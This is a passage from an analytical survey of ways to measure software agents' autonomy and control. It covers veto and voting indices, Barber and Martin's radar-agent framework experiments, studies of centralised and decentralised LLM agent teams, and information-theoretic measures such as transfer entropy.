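Suppose Copy A makes 100 decisions in a day and an overseer, who may veto any of them, blocks 2. If we score Copy A by the share of its decisions that went ahead unblocked, it gets 0.98. If we treat the arrangement as a vote in which both sides must agree, the Banzhaf index gives Copy A and the overseer one half each. If the overseer then blocks nothing for a year, Copy A's share of unblocked decisions rises to 1, but its Banzhaf index is still one half.

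The figures differ because the first measures freedom from actual interference, while the second is closer to freedom as the political philosopher Philip Pettit understands it. Pettit argues that a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power goes unused. He calls this condition domination. For example, a slave with a kind master may do as they like every day, but only while the master stays kind.

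Barber and Martin's definition is about freedom from intervention, which suggests the first kind of freedom. But a framework lists who has the right to decide, so a score calculated from it measures something closer to the second. The two kinds match only when agents use every right they have.

The count of actual vetoes seems the better measure for an agent as simple as Copy A. If its program never takes the overseer into account, an unused veto changes none of its decisions. The count is less reliable for an agent that learns, because such an agent may stop proposing whatever the overseer tends to block. A year without vetoes could therefore mean that the overseer has left the agent alone or that the agent has learned to obey. An experiment could distinguish the two by removing the veto.

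The terms of the veto matter too. Pettit objects to arbitrary power, which its holder can use without answering to the people it affects. An overseer who may block only files above a published size limit, and must give a reason each time, has much less power over Copy A than one who may block anything.

A half is a poor estimate of a veto's strength, which depends on how many times the overseer can use it and what happens afterwards. Suppose Copy A is choosing one of five servers. An overseer with one veto can rule out one server, and Copy A picks from the other four. An overseer with four vetoes can rule out every server except their favourite, and so make the whole choice.

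### Combining goals and dividing them

Barber and Martin score each goal separately and leave open how much each should weigh in an overall assessment. The choice of weights can determine the result. For example, suppose a program pays 980 of a company's bills, at $10 each, on its own judgement and another 20, at $10,000 each, on a manager's orders. It scores 1 for each small bill and 0 for each large one. If every payment has the same weight, its overall score is 0.98. If every dollar has the same weight, its score is about 0.05, because it controlled only $9,800 of the $209,800 paid.

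The manager who wants to know how often the program needs attention should weight the score by number of payments, while the auditor who wants to know how much of the company's money the program controls should weight it by dollars. Neither can use an overall score without knowing its weights.

Some comparisons do not need weights. A second program that decided alone about both kinds of bill would be more autonomous than the first, because it does at least as well on each goal and better on one. But a third program with a 0.4 share in deciding about both kinds would be more autonomous than the first if the small bills had a weight below 0.4, and less autonomous if the weight were above 0.4. In cases like this, it is more honest to report the separate scores.

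Even with agreed weights, the same behavior can get different scores depending on how finely the analyst divides a goal. Suppose a program orders Copy B to fetch report 12 but lets it choose the server, time, download method and folder. If fetching report 12 counts as a single decision, the program made it and Copy B scores 0. If the other four choices also count, Copy B made four of the five decisions and scores 0.8. If the analyst also divides the order itself into choices of author, year and title, there are seven decisions and Copy B scores 0.57.

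The group's early work already had this problem. McKay and Barber divided the completion of a goal into planning its subgoals, allocating them and executing them, and noted that the subgoals "may themselves need to be further planned for". An agent with no say in the plan can therefore have complete control at the next level down. Army officers, for example, may receive an objective from above and decide how to reach it.

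Barber and Martin's best defence is that their scores are always relative to a goal. Copy B is command-driven for the goal of collecting the reports and locally autonomous for the goal of fetching report 12. This defence works well for describing a single agent. Anyone comparing two agents still has to use the same list of goals for both, and should choose it before seeing the scores, since a different list could reverse the ranking.

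An alternative is to count options. Martin and Barber mention Osawa's work on a pursuit game, in which several predators try to catch their prey. Osawa defined a predator's freedom as the number of plans open to it. Combining decisions multiplies the number of options, so it is convenient to take logarithms, which add. If the order to Copy B picks one report out of 64, it settles log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If Copy B then picks one of 4 servers and one of 2 times, it settles 2 + 1 = 3 bits, a third of the total of 9. Dividing the choice of report into smaller steps no longer changes the result. Choosing one of 8 years and then one of 8 reports from that year still comes to 3 + 3 = 6 bits.

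This method's result depends much less on how the analyst divides a goal, but the method treats all options as equally important. If Copy B could choose among 64 identical servers, it would get 6 bits for a choice that nobody cares about, as many as the other program got for choosing the report. The analyst would still have to decide which differences between options to count.

### Measures of autonomy and power

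Brainov and Hexmoor, like Falcone and Castelfranchi, treated autonomy as a relation to a particular party, such as a user or another agent. Their measure of relative autonomy therefore needs a separate number for each pair of agents, while Barber and Martin's needs only one for each agent and goal.

Hexmoor also modelled an absolute form of autonomy, meaning an agent's liberty over its own preferences, and linked it closely to power. In this model, belonging to a group of similar agents changes both. Liberty over preferences is quite different from control over decisions, since Copy B might be free to prefer one report and still have to fetch another.

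Marino and colleagues (2026) measure power in a workflow, a process made up of steps that different agents can carry out. They represent the workflow as a Petri net, a kind of diagram with places and transitions. A place holds tokens, which stand for resources or for the stage the process has reached. A transition is a step that can happen only when every place leading into it holds enough tokens. When it happens, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places it leads to.

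For example, collecting a report might consist of finding, downloading and filing it. A token starts in the first place and moves one place with each step, so nobody can file a report before someone has downloaded it. A step can also put tokens in two places at once, which starts two parallel branches. A later step that needs a token from each branch must wait for both.

Marino and colleagues label each step with the agents that are able to perform it, and then calculate four measures:

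- **Usability** gives an agent credit for every step it can perform, divided by the number of agents that can perform that step, and averages the result over the possible runs of the process.
- The **gatekeeper** index gives credit for steps that other steps directly depend on, again divided among the agents that can perform them.
- The **Shapley–Shubik** index imagines the agents joining a group one at a time in random order. An agent's index is the probability that the group can complete the process as soon as that agent joins, but not before.
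- The **Banzhaf** index works as it does for votes, except that a group wins if its members can complete the process between them.

They tried the measures on simple workflows with three agents, here called X, Y and Z. The table gives the agents' shares in that order.

| Workflow | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps in a row, the last of which only X can perform | 0.41, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
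| Two parallel branches, one for X or Y and the other for Z only | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 |

In the first workflow, nobody can finish without X, and X can do everything alone, so both voting indices give X all the power. The gatekeeper index does not reflect X's special position at all, because no step depends on the last one. Usability reflects it only slightly, partly because the average includes unfinished runs, in which the last step has not yet happened. If the average covered only complete runs, X's share would be 0.56.

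The second workflow has the same structure as the vote with 50, 49 and 1. Every winning group must include Z and at least one of X and Y, so Z gets three fifths of the power on the Banzhaf index, as the program with 50 votes did.

The measures differ even more for table football, which Marino and colleagues modelled as a workflow that moves the ball from defence to midfield to attack and into the goal. The chance that a pass succeeds depends on how much of the next zone the team's players cover. In a team with four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, usability is 0.153 for each defender and 0.056 for each attacker. The Banzhaf index reverses the order, with 0.057 for each defender and 0.213 for each attacker. Defenders rank higher on usability because every run starts with them, while attackers rank higher on the Banzhaf index because there are only two of them and nobody else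 can score.

Of the four measures, the voting indices are the more convincing guide to who can hold up a process, but the computation they require grows quickly. Each additional agent doubles the number of possible groups, so 20 agents can form more than a million. Marino and colleagues therefore consider the indices unsuitable for real organisations, whose workflows tend to be much larger than the paper's examples.

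A more basic difficulty in measuring autonomy is that these measures start from what agents can do. Marino and colleagues distinguish this operational power from institutional power, which comes from rules and recognised positions, and measure only operational power. They also assume that agents perform every step as soon as it becomes possible, so the agents never decide whether to act.

Treating orders and approvals as steps doesn't bring authority into the model, because the Banzhaf index depends only on who must take part for the process to finish. Suppose Copy A chooses a report, an overseer approves the choice and Copy A downloads the report. Neither can complete the process alone, so each has a Banzhaf share of a half. Now suppose a program orders Copy B to download a particular report and Copy B does so. Again, neither can complete the process alone, so each has a half. Both copies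 have the same share, although only Copy A chose which report to download.

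## Simulations that change who decides

Rules of authority specify how much control each agent formally has, but not whether the division of control affects the results. Martin and Barber tested this in 2006 by giving identical software agents the same task under different frameworks and comparing their performance.

The agents managed ships' radars, as in the group's earlier demonstration. Each agent set the frequency of its ship's single radar. The simulator rated the interference from each source from 0 to 100, with higher ratings for radars that were closer together and had more similar frequencies. It then added up the ratings for the whole system. The main experiments used three ships at equal distances from a central point. A fourth ship at the centre, like a fishing boat that happened to be in the area, had a radar that was half as strong as the others and had no agent controlling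 it.

### Three ways to choose a frequency

In each processing phase of the simulation, an agent could try once to find better frequencies. The agents then acted, the simulator updated the environment, and the agents took new sensor readings.

An agent that decided alone needed only one phase. Because changing frequency had drawbacks, the agent had a one-in-four chance of keeping its current frequency, even if there was interference with its radar. Otherwise, it looked for a frequency that would reduce interference in the whole system. If the frequency it found would increase interference by no more than 15 percent, it had a one-in-two chance of adopting it anyway. Accepting a small increase helps when no single change would reduce interference but two changes in a row would.

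A master needed two phases. In the first, it searched for better frequencies for its own radar and its followers' radars, changed its own frequency and sent out orders. It did not search if every radar under its control was already clear, and it adopted a plan only if the plan reduced interference. The followers waited until the second phase, when they received their orders and changed frequency.

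A consensus group needed at least three phases:

1. Each agent made a plan for the whole group, just as a master would, and sent it to the others along with up-to-date details of its own radar, including its position.
2. Each agent used these details to correct its picture of the situation. It then voted for the plan that it expected to leave the least interference, or for leaving everything as it was.
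3. The agents counted the votes, and each changed its own frequency to fit the winning plan. A fixed rule settled ties.

The vote improved on the 2000 demonstration by Barber and colleagues, where the lowest estimate won automatically. A plan from a badly informed agent now needed votes from agents with better information.

### Results in 72 situations

Martin and Barber compared the previous section's five frameworks for three agents: all deciding alone, one master with two followers, all three in consensus, and two mixed arrangements. They used 72 situations (2 × 2 × 2 × 9), which differed in four ways. Communication between the agents either worked or didn't, and agents either could or couldn't sense the other radars' positions. Interference was either mutual or affected only radars level with or north of the source. The ships were at one of nine distances from the centre, from 0, the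 hardest, to 58, where any choice of frequencies would work.

Martin and Barber ran each framework 200 times in each situation, with different starting frequencies, for a total of 72,000 simulations. Some starting frequencies were so good that every framework did well, so the raw totals were a poor way to compare the frameworks. They therefore compared each framework with the average of all five from the same starting frequencies. If *p* is the interference under one framework and *q* is the average, the score is (*p* − *q*)/*q*. For example, a framework that left interference of 40 when the average was 50 would score −0.2, or 20 percent less interference than average.

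The table gives the share of situations in which each framework was best. The simulations also included systems of four to eight agents, and the last column covers those with eight.

| Framework | Three agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| All decide alone | 44% | 31% |
| One master commands all the others | 4% | 6% |
| All in consensus | 13% | 21% |
| A master and followers, with the rest deciding alone | 13% | 3% |
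| Two agents in consensus, with the third deciding alone | 0% | – |
| A consensus group alongside a master and followers | – | 4% |
| No clear winner | 26% | 36% |

No framework was best in every case. Consensus was best more often as the number of agents rose from three to eight, which Martin and Barber considered the only significant trend, though a small one. Deciding alone was best in anywhere from 29 percent of cases, with six agents, to 47 percent, with seven, and showed no pattern as the number of agents rose.

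The percentages depend heavily on which situations the experimenters included. In half of the 72, no messages could get through, so a master could not give orders and a consensus group could not vote. Martin and Barber give an example of how much the situation mattered: deciding alone suited situations without communication, and consensus suited those with it. If communication had failed in a tenth of the situations instead of half, deciding alone would probably have won far less often. The 44 percent therefore reflects this set of situations and does not measure the general value of independence.

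Followers who lost contact with their master just waited for orders. They made no decisions, like the idle program that Barber and Martin's definition excludes, but a count of interventions would make them look fully autonomous.

### Control, capability and performance

In these simulations, the agents had the same abilities under every framework, and Martin and Barber point out that all of them could operate with complete control over their own decisions. Performance changed when only the framework and its procedure changed. This is good evidence that control can vary while capability stays fixed, and that differences in control have practical consequences.

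However, more autonomy did not always lead to better results, because performance depended on how the agents shared control as well as on how much they kept over their own goals. By the scores from the previous section, the three agents' total autonomy is 3 when all decide alone, 2 in each of the mixed frameworks, and 1 under either a single master or full consensus. If performance depended only on this total, the two mixed frameworks would always tie, as would the single master and full consensus, and only deciding alone could win outright. But three of the other four frameworks won outright in some situations.

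The experiments are less informative about why. Only agents that decided alone could accept a slightly worse solution, so they could escape dead ends that a master could not. Only consensus groups exchanged positions as part of making a decision. An agent that could not sense positions assumed that the other radars were very far away, so it had a poor basis for assigning their frequencies. Consensus groups may therefore have won some situations because their members had better information. In Barber and Martin's terms, that would be an effect of belief influence, not of who made the decision.

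Martin and Barber partly acknowledged this. They described their procedures as examples and accepted that consensus might do badly everywhere if the method of negotiation were poor. They claimed only that the framework can affect performance in a given system. The results support this claim if a framework includes the procedure the agents use under it. To isolate the effect of control, an experimenter would have to give every agent the same search rule and the same information. The extra phases could stay, because orders and votes take time to send, and sharing control therefore involves some delay.

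These experiments could not test a method of measuring autonomy, because the experimenters assigned the frameworks, which set each agent's autonomy by definition. Nobody tried to infer the framework from the radars' behaviour. Performance would have been an unreliable guide, since a follower whose master found it a clear frequency did as well as an agent that found its own.

### Switching while the system runs

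If different frameworks suit different situations, agents might do better by changing frameworks as the situation changes. The idea came from contingency theory, a 1960s theory that the best way to organise a group of people depends on conditions.

To test it, Martin and Barber generated 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations. At every change, separate coin tosses determined whether communication worked, whether agents could sense positions, and which way interference spread. The ships moved gradually outwards and then back in. The simulator also gave every radar a new random frequency at each change, so the agents could not settle on one solution.

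Agents that could switch looked up how well each framework had done in the current situation. From each framework's expected improvement over their present one, they subtracted the drawbacks of switching, including the messages required and the penalty for leaving an agreement. They then tried to set up the framework with the greatest net benefit, if they could communicate with every agent it involved. One agent managed the negotiation, in which the agents proposed frameworks, accepted or rejected them, and confirmed the outcome.

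Martin and Barber compared these agents with agents that kept one of the five frameworks throughout and with agents that switched at random. The random switching tested whether change alone helped. It would be impossible in practice, because agents choosing at random would never agree on a framework. The experimenters therefore gave them all the same sequence of random numbers.

The agents that chose their framework had less interference than every alternative in all 20 scenarios. If they had been no better than one of the alternatives, they would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of beating it in every scenario.

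The agents had a large advantage, though, because the results they looked up came from the first experiment, which had covered every framework in every situation they could meet. Martin and Barber acknowledged that agents in the real world would rarely have such a complete record, but reported that agents using a few simple rules instead had done similarly well in Martin's doctoral research. They also expected switching to help only where situations change during operation, the changes are slow enough for the agents to respond, and the best framework differs from one situation to another by a useful margin.

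Other research on adjustable autonomy concentrated on people adjusting the autonomy of machines. Martin and Barber list Mars rovers, life-support systems for long space flights, oil refineries and programs that schedule meetings. People wanted these systems to work alone most of the time but needed to be able to step in for safety or repairs. The radar experiments involved no people, so safety and trust were not at issue, and performance was the only reason to change who decided.

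Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues (2014), in *A dynamic measurement of agent autonomy in the layered adjustable autonomy model*, proposed adjusting an agent's autonomy based on a measurement of it. They considered it risky to give agents complete control over their own autonomy and inefficient for people to set it by hand. In their model, formulas measure the agent's autonomy, and rules based on the result determine when the system should guide the agent or hold it back. Each intervention changes the agent's autonomy, so the measurement soon becomes out of date.

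### Central and decentralised teams of language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran similar comparisons with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents read and write text and can use tools such as web search. In a centralised team, one agent typically divides the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. In a decentralised team, the agents decide among themselves how to do this.

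*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team: one with a coordinator, one of equals who debated until they agreed, one with both a coordinator and direct discussion, and one whose members did not communicate. This made 260 combinations, leaving out a few for a model that Anthropic had withdrawn. Every arrangement used the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks, rounded to whole percentages.

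| Benchmark | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 33% |

The choice between a team and a single agent mattered far more than who ran the team. A coordinated team did 28 percentage points better than a single agent at financial analysis and 29 points worse in PlanCraft. The two kinds of team were never more than about 5 points apart. The difference of about a point on SWE-bench Verified means little, because each model attempted only 20 of its tasks. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which involves typing commands into a computer, a coordinator reduced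 the success rate from 34 to 28 percent.

Kim and colleagues attributed the contrast to how easily a job can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, making an item might only require looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. Coordinated teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, which every agent could already see. Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

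They also put models of different strength in charge of one another. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than the reverse in all three companies' model families. With Anthropic's models, this arrangement even beat an all-strong team, by 42 percent to 32 percent, although similar mixtures did worse than all-strong teams with OpenAI's and Google's models. The agent with the most control therefore does not have to be the most capable one, even when the aim is the best results.

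Since no arrangement was best everywhere, it makes sense to choose one for each task, as the radar agents did. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses among six methods of working together, including voting, debate and following a plan. It scores each attempt by its quality minus a penalty for the resources it used. Unlike the radar agents, the program starts without a record and learns from its own results. In a simulation where the experimenters had defined how good each method was, it chose the best method 82 percent of the time and did better than using any single method throughout. In small tests on real benchmarks, with ten questions for each method, no method beat the best single model working alone.

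Chen and colleagues also varied which agent was officially accountable for the result while keeping the method the same. This made a difference only when the method passed the final work through the accountable agent. An analyst who calculated control from official accountability alone would therefore have been wrong about some of these teams.

### What else changed along with control

The comparisons of language-model teams have the same problem as the radar experiments. Changing who decides usually changes something else too. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), teams of up to five agents worked on sets of 20 programming tasks. In one experiment each agent received its tasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own tasks and exchanged messages as they worked.

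The teams with assigned tasks were faster, with a median speed 1.36 times that of a single agent. Teams that chose their own tasks were slower than a single agent, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. They also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4. Their agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work and started tasks before finishing the ones they depended on. But choosing freely let the other agents take over a slow agent's remaining work, which cut the typical wait for the slowest agent from 2.64 seconds to 1.42.

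However, the experimenters assigned the tasks. A coordinating agent would have spent some of the team's time reading and assigning them, and might have assigned them badly. The results are strong evidence that a good division of labour is worth having, but weaker evidence for putting an agent in charge of it.

Information is harder to separate from control. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four ways for agents to divide up roles. An AI judge rated their solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1, and a pilot with eight agents gave these averages:

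| How agents got their roles | Quality |
|---|---|
| A coordinator assigned them | 0.640 |
| Agents took turns, saw the finished work of those before them and chose their own roles | 0.724 |
| Agents announced their intentions, then all chose | 0.510 |
| All chose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

Dochkina concluded that something between outside control and full autonomy works best. Taking turns also beat using a coordinator by 12 to 14 percent in later tests with 16 agents and three stronger models. But agents that took turns had the same control over their roles as agents that chose all at once, and neither group chose when to act. The groups differed in what they could see, so the gap between 0.724 and 0.503 is better evidence for the value of seeing others' finished work than for limiting autonomy.

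The same study more directly compared agents that chose their roles freely with agents that kept fixed ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with free choice (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5, a weaker model, did worse (0.519 against 0.574). The benefit of controlling one's own role may depend on capability, even though control and capability are separate.

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tried to make the amount of delegation adjustable on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a central system handles the whole request, planning the work, choosing agents and reviewing their output. At 1, the system is decentralised, and agents decide for themselves whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. In between, a coordinator breaks the request into pieces and sends each one at random to the central system or the decentralised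 one. The pieces are small at settings up to 0.5 and larger above that. Within each of these two ranges, a higher setting sends more pieces to the decentralised system.

The simulations covered 15 settings, all with the same model and the same five agents. In five of six comparisons, a setting between full centralisation and full decentralisation gave the highest average accuracy. In the sixth, on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles called BBH, full decentralisation was best, with 95 percent.

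The BBH results also show a flaw in the dial. Accuracy rose from 22 percent at 0 to 75 percent at 0.0001, although the central system still handled practically every piece. The jump more likely came from breaking the request into pieces than from such a tiny increase in delegation, but Peng and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of splitting from other changes. The dial is a convenient way to label settings, but a higher number does not always mean that the agents have more control. At 0.5 every piece goes to the decentralised system, while at 0.5001 nearly every piece goes to the central one, and the pieces are larger.

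*Tool-RoCo* (2025), a test for teams of robots, has a similar difficulty. It ranks four arrangements by increasing autonomy. In the lowest, one central model runs the team. In the second, the central model also chooses which robots to activate. By Barber and Martin's measure, the second gives the other agents no more autonomy than the first, because the central model makes the only new decision.

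### Orders compared with comments

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, came closest to changing only the authority to give orders. Their teams used product details and customer reviews to write business reports on 43 laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all language models. Two teams reported on each laptop. In one, the manager could send work back and require changes up to twice, while in the other the manager could only comment. Both teams had the same models in the same roles, and the workers had the same instructions.

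In Barber and Martin's terms, a required change is a task assignment and a comment is belief influence, so the experiment tests the distinction their definition rests on. Five AI judges rated the reports from teams without orders as slightly more useful, by 4.72 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, and slightly clearer. The teams with orders used about 50 percent more text while they worked. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which, they preferred the reports written without orders in 21 of 39 choices, no better than chance. The effect on quality is therefore small and may reflect the AI judges' preferences.

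The effect on the writing is more convincing, because it does not depend on the judges. Agachan and colleagues counted hedging words such as "may" and "could". The first drafts from the two kinds of team had about the same number. When ordered to revise, the writers typically kept most of the draft but added about two hedging words per thousand.

Even here, the teams differed in more than the manager's authority. A manager with authority read everything the team had produced, while a manager without it read only the latest piece of work. When the manager could only comment, the work always moved on to the next agent, so the writer never revised. The extra hedging may therefore have come from revising itself rather than from being ordered to revise. A third kind of team, in which the writer could choose whether to revise after a comment, would help distinguish these explanations.

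The manager's power to reject drafts had little visible effect when it went unused. In 11 of the 43 runs the manager never sent anything back, and those reports did about as well as the ones written without orders. But the workers had the same instructions in both teams, so their instructions didn't mention that the manager could reject a draft. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when agents know they can be overruled and adapt in advance.

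The manager's orders also carried no penalty for writers that ignored them, whereas a radar agent that refused a task had broken an agreement and incurred a penalty. Even so, the writers returned only one of 34 revisions unchanged.

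## Statistical measures of influence between agents

Often nobody outside a system knows its rules about who decides what. A company that runs programs from several suppliers may have only a log of what each program did and when, but that log can still contain evidence of who decides. If another program's last message predicts Copy B's next download, and Copy B's own earlier activity doesn't improve the prediction, Copy B is probably not deciding much. Copy A is probably deciding for itself if its own state predicts its next step and other programs' messages improve the prediction only a little.

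Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines, turned this idea into formulas between 2006 and 2010. The formulas substitute prediction for control, and most of their weaknesses come from the difference between the two.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before we find it out. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

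H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four servers has 2 bits. If Copy A uses one server nine times in ten and another the rest of the time, the entropy of its choice is only about 0.47 bits, because a guess will usually be right.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty that knowing Y removes: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

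I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

It is the extra help that Y gives in predicting X, on top of any help from Z.

### What an agent's own past adds

Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed measuring autonomy by how much an agent's present state reveals about its next state to someone who already knows its surroundings. In a multi-agent system, the surroundings include the other agents. Let Sₙ be the agent's state at step n and Eₙ the state of its surroundings. The measure is then

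Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ),

where m is the number of earlier steps of the surroundings to include. In the simplest case, m = 0, this equals H(Sₙ₊₁|Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁|Sₙ,Eₙ). An agent whose surroundings settle everything it does gets 0, because H(Sₙ₊₁|Eₙ) is 0. Subtracting H(Sₙ₊₁|Sₙ,Eₙ) removes any credit for pure randomness, so Sanchis's travelling program would gain nothing by jumping to a random computer.

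Bertschinger and colleagues intended this measure for agents that cannot influence their surroundings. For an agent that controls its surroundings completely, they recommended ignoring the surroundings and using A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ).

Suppose in each round an agent privately draws a random bit, another agent sends it a random bit, and the agent then picks server 0 or server 1. The table gives the information about the pick, in bits, under five rules. The two random bits are independent in every row except the last.

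| How the agent picks | Own bit, given the other's (A₀) | Own bit alone (A*) | Other's bit alone | Other's bit, given its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the other's bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeats its own earlier bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores both and tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats its own bit, which always equals the other's | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

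Under the fourth rule, exclusive-or, the other agent's bit determines whether the agent's choice is kept or swapped. That bit alone carries no information about the pick, because a swap is as likely to lead to server 0 as to server 1. Once we know the agent's own bit, the other agent's bit carries 1 bit of information, since it determines the pick. But the agent's own bit also carries 1 bit of information once we know the other's, so the agent gets the maximum score on A₀ even though the other agent can overturn any choice.

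Bertschinger and colleagues recognised that in such cases neither side alone is the cause. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tried to separate the cases by dividing the information into four parts: unique to the agent's state, unique to the surroundings, available from either (shared), and available only from both together (synergistic). A₀ is the agent's unique information plus the synergistic information, while A* is the agent's unique information plus the shared information. They suggested that the agent's unique information alone might be the best measure, but left the question open.

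The exclusive-or agent scores 0 by that standard, which isn't clearly right either. If the other agent sends its bit blindly, it only adds noise. If it sees the agent's bit first, it can choose the message that produces the server it wants, and so control every pick. As long as it wants each server half the time, regardless of the agent's bit, the log looks the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from those bits could distinguish the noise from the control.

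A score in bits also differs from the share of decisions that the agent makes itself. Suppose the agent uses its own bit in half of the rounds and obeys the other agent in the rest. If it alternates in a pattern that the analyst knows, it scores 0.5 on average. If an unrecorded coin toss determines which it does in each round, A₀ is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, although the agent still decides half the time.

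### Tests on simulated agents

Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, a simulated self-maintaining cell, and gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, note that gliders had measurable autonomy in open space, because their state was essential for predicting their next one. But most collisions destroyed the glider, and the measure could not handle a glider that no longer existed. The same gap matters for software agents, because shutting one down is about the most drastic thing an overseer can do to it.

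Ingel and colleagues applied the measure to programs that learned by trial and error. In one task, a program had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which was hidden in some repetitions. They trained the program 30 times at each of 11 probabilities of hiding the pattern. A₀ made up only a small part of the total information about the program's next memory state when the pattern was visible at least half the time, but most of it when the pattern was hidden more often and the program had to rely on its memory.

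They then gave the programs false symbols 20 percent of the time. Among programs trained with the pattern mostly hidden, those with more unique information in their memory tended to cope better. This is good evidence that the measure detects reliance on internal memory. However, nobody was giving these programs orders, so the test couldn't show whether the measure also detects freedom from command.

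### Linear prediction

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) took a similar approach with simpler statistics. In 1969, the economist Clive Granger had proposed that one series of measurements causes another, in a statistical sense, if adding the first's past to the second's own past improves predictions of the second. Seth reversed this test, calling a variable "G-autonomous" if adding its own past to the past of outside variables improves predictions of its future.

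The calculation requires two linear predictions of the agent's behaviour, X. One uses only the past of the outside variables, Z, and leaves errors ε. The other also uses the past of X and leaves errors ε′. For a single variable, the formula that Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) give in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* reduces to

G-autonomy = ln(var(ε) / var(ε′)).

If adding the agent's own past cuts the variance of the errors from 4 to 1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the variance doesn't change, the score is ln 1, or 0.

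Transfer entropy from Y to X is the conditional mutual information between Y's past and X's next state, given X's own past. The last column of the table above is an example. Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality and transfer entropy differ only by a factor of 2 when the variables have a joint normal distribution. By the same algebra, a fall in error variance from 4 to 1 corresponds to exactly 1 bit of autonomy.

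Linear prediction is easier to estimate from limited data, but it can miss nonlinear relationships. Under the exclusive-or rule, neither bit is correlated with the pick, so a linear prediction from both is no better than a guess. The agent's G-autonomy is therefore 0, even though its A₀ is 1.

Seth tested G-autonomy on a simulation of predators and prey and found that evolutionary adaptation increased it. Bown and Martin thought his results matched intuition well, but intuition is a weak standard for finding out who is in charge. The radar simulations would have been a harder test, because the experimenters knew which agent was giving the orders.

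Barrett and colleagues pointed out that if one variable exactly duplicates another, neither appears autonomous, because each one's past is available from the other. A backup program that mirrored Copy A's state would reduce Copy A's score to 0 without ever contacting it. They proposed scoring the two as a single unit, which restores the pair's autonomy score but prevents an analyst from telling whether one member leads the other.

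### What to record, and how often

The result also depends on what the analyst records. Bown and Martin give the example of a driverless car whose passenger talks on the phone. Measured second by second, the passenger's activity doesn't help predict the car's speed, so the car looks autonomous. But the passenger also tells the car to go to a café, then a school, then the shops. Someone who records only these commands and the car's location every half hour will find that the passenger fully determines where the car goes.

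Barber and Martin's definition can handle this example because it scores each goal separately. The car decides how to steer and brake, and the passenger decides where to go. Choosing a timescale for the statistics has roughly the same effect as choosing a goal in their definition, but researchers can more easily do it without noticing.

A tape player is a harder case because it seems to determine itself if the analyst looks only at its sound. Its earlier output predicts its later output perfectly once someone has heard the tape often enough, and a musician playing along has no effect on it. Bown and Martin suggest recording other variables, such as which tape is in the machine, whether it is playing and how loud it is. The analyst can then see that a person makes all the choices. But picking those variables requires some knowledge of tape players, and someone with only a log from an unfamiliar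 program may not know what the equivalents are.

Regular orders are also hard to detect with transfer entropy. Suppose another program orders Copy B to fetch reports in alphabetical order. Once Copy B has fetched report C, anyone can predict that it will fetch report D, so the orders add nothing to the prediction and the transfer entropy is 0. Bown and Martin warn of this result when a predictable system directly determines another.

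### Common causes and hidden agents

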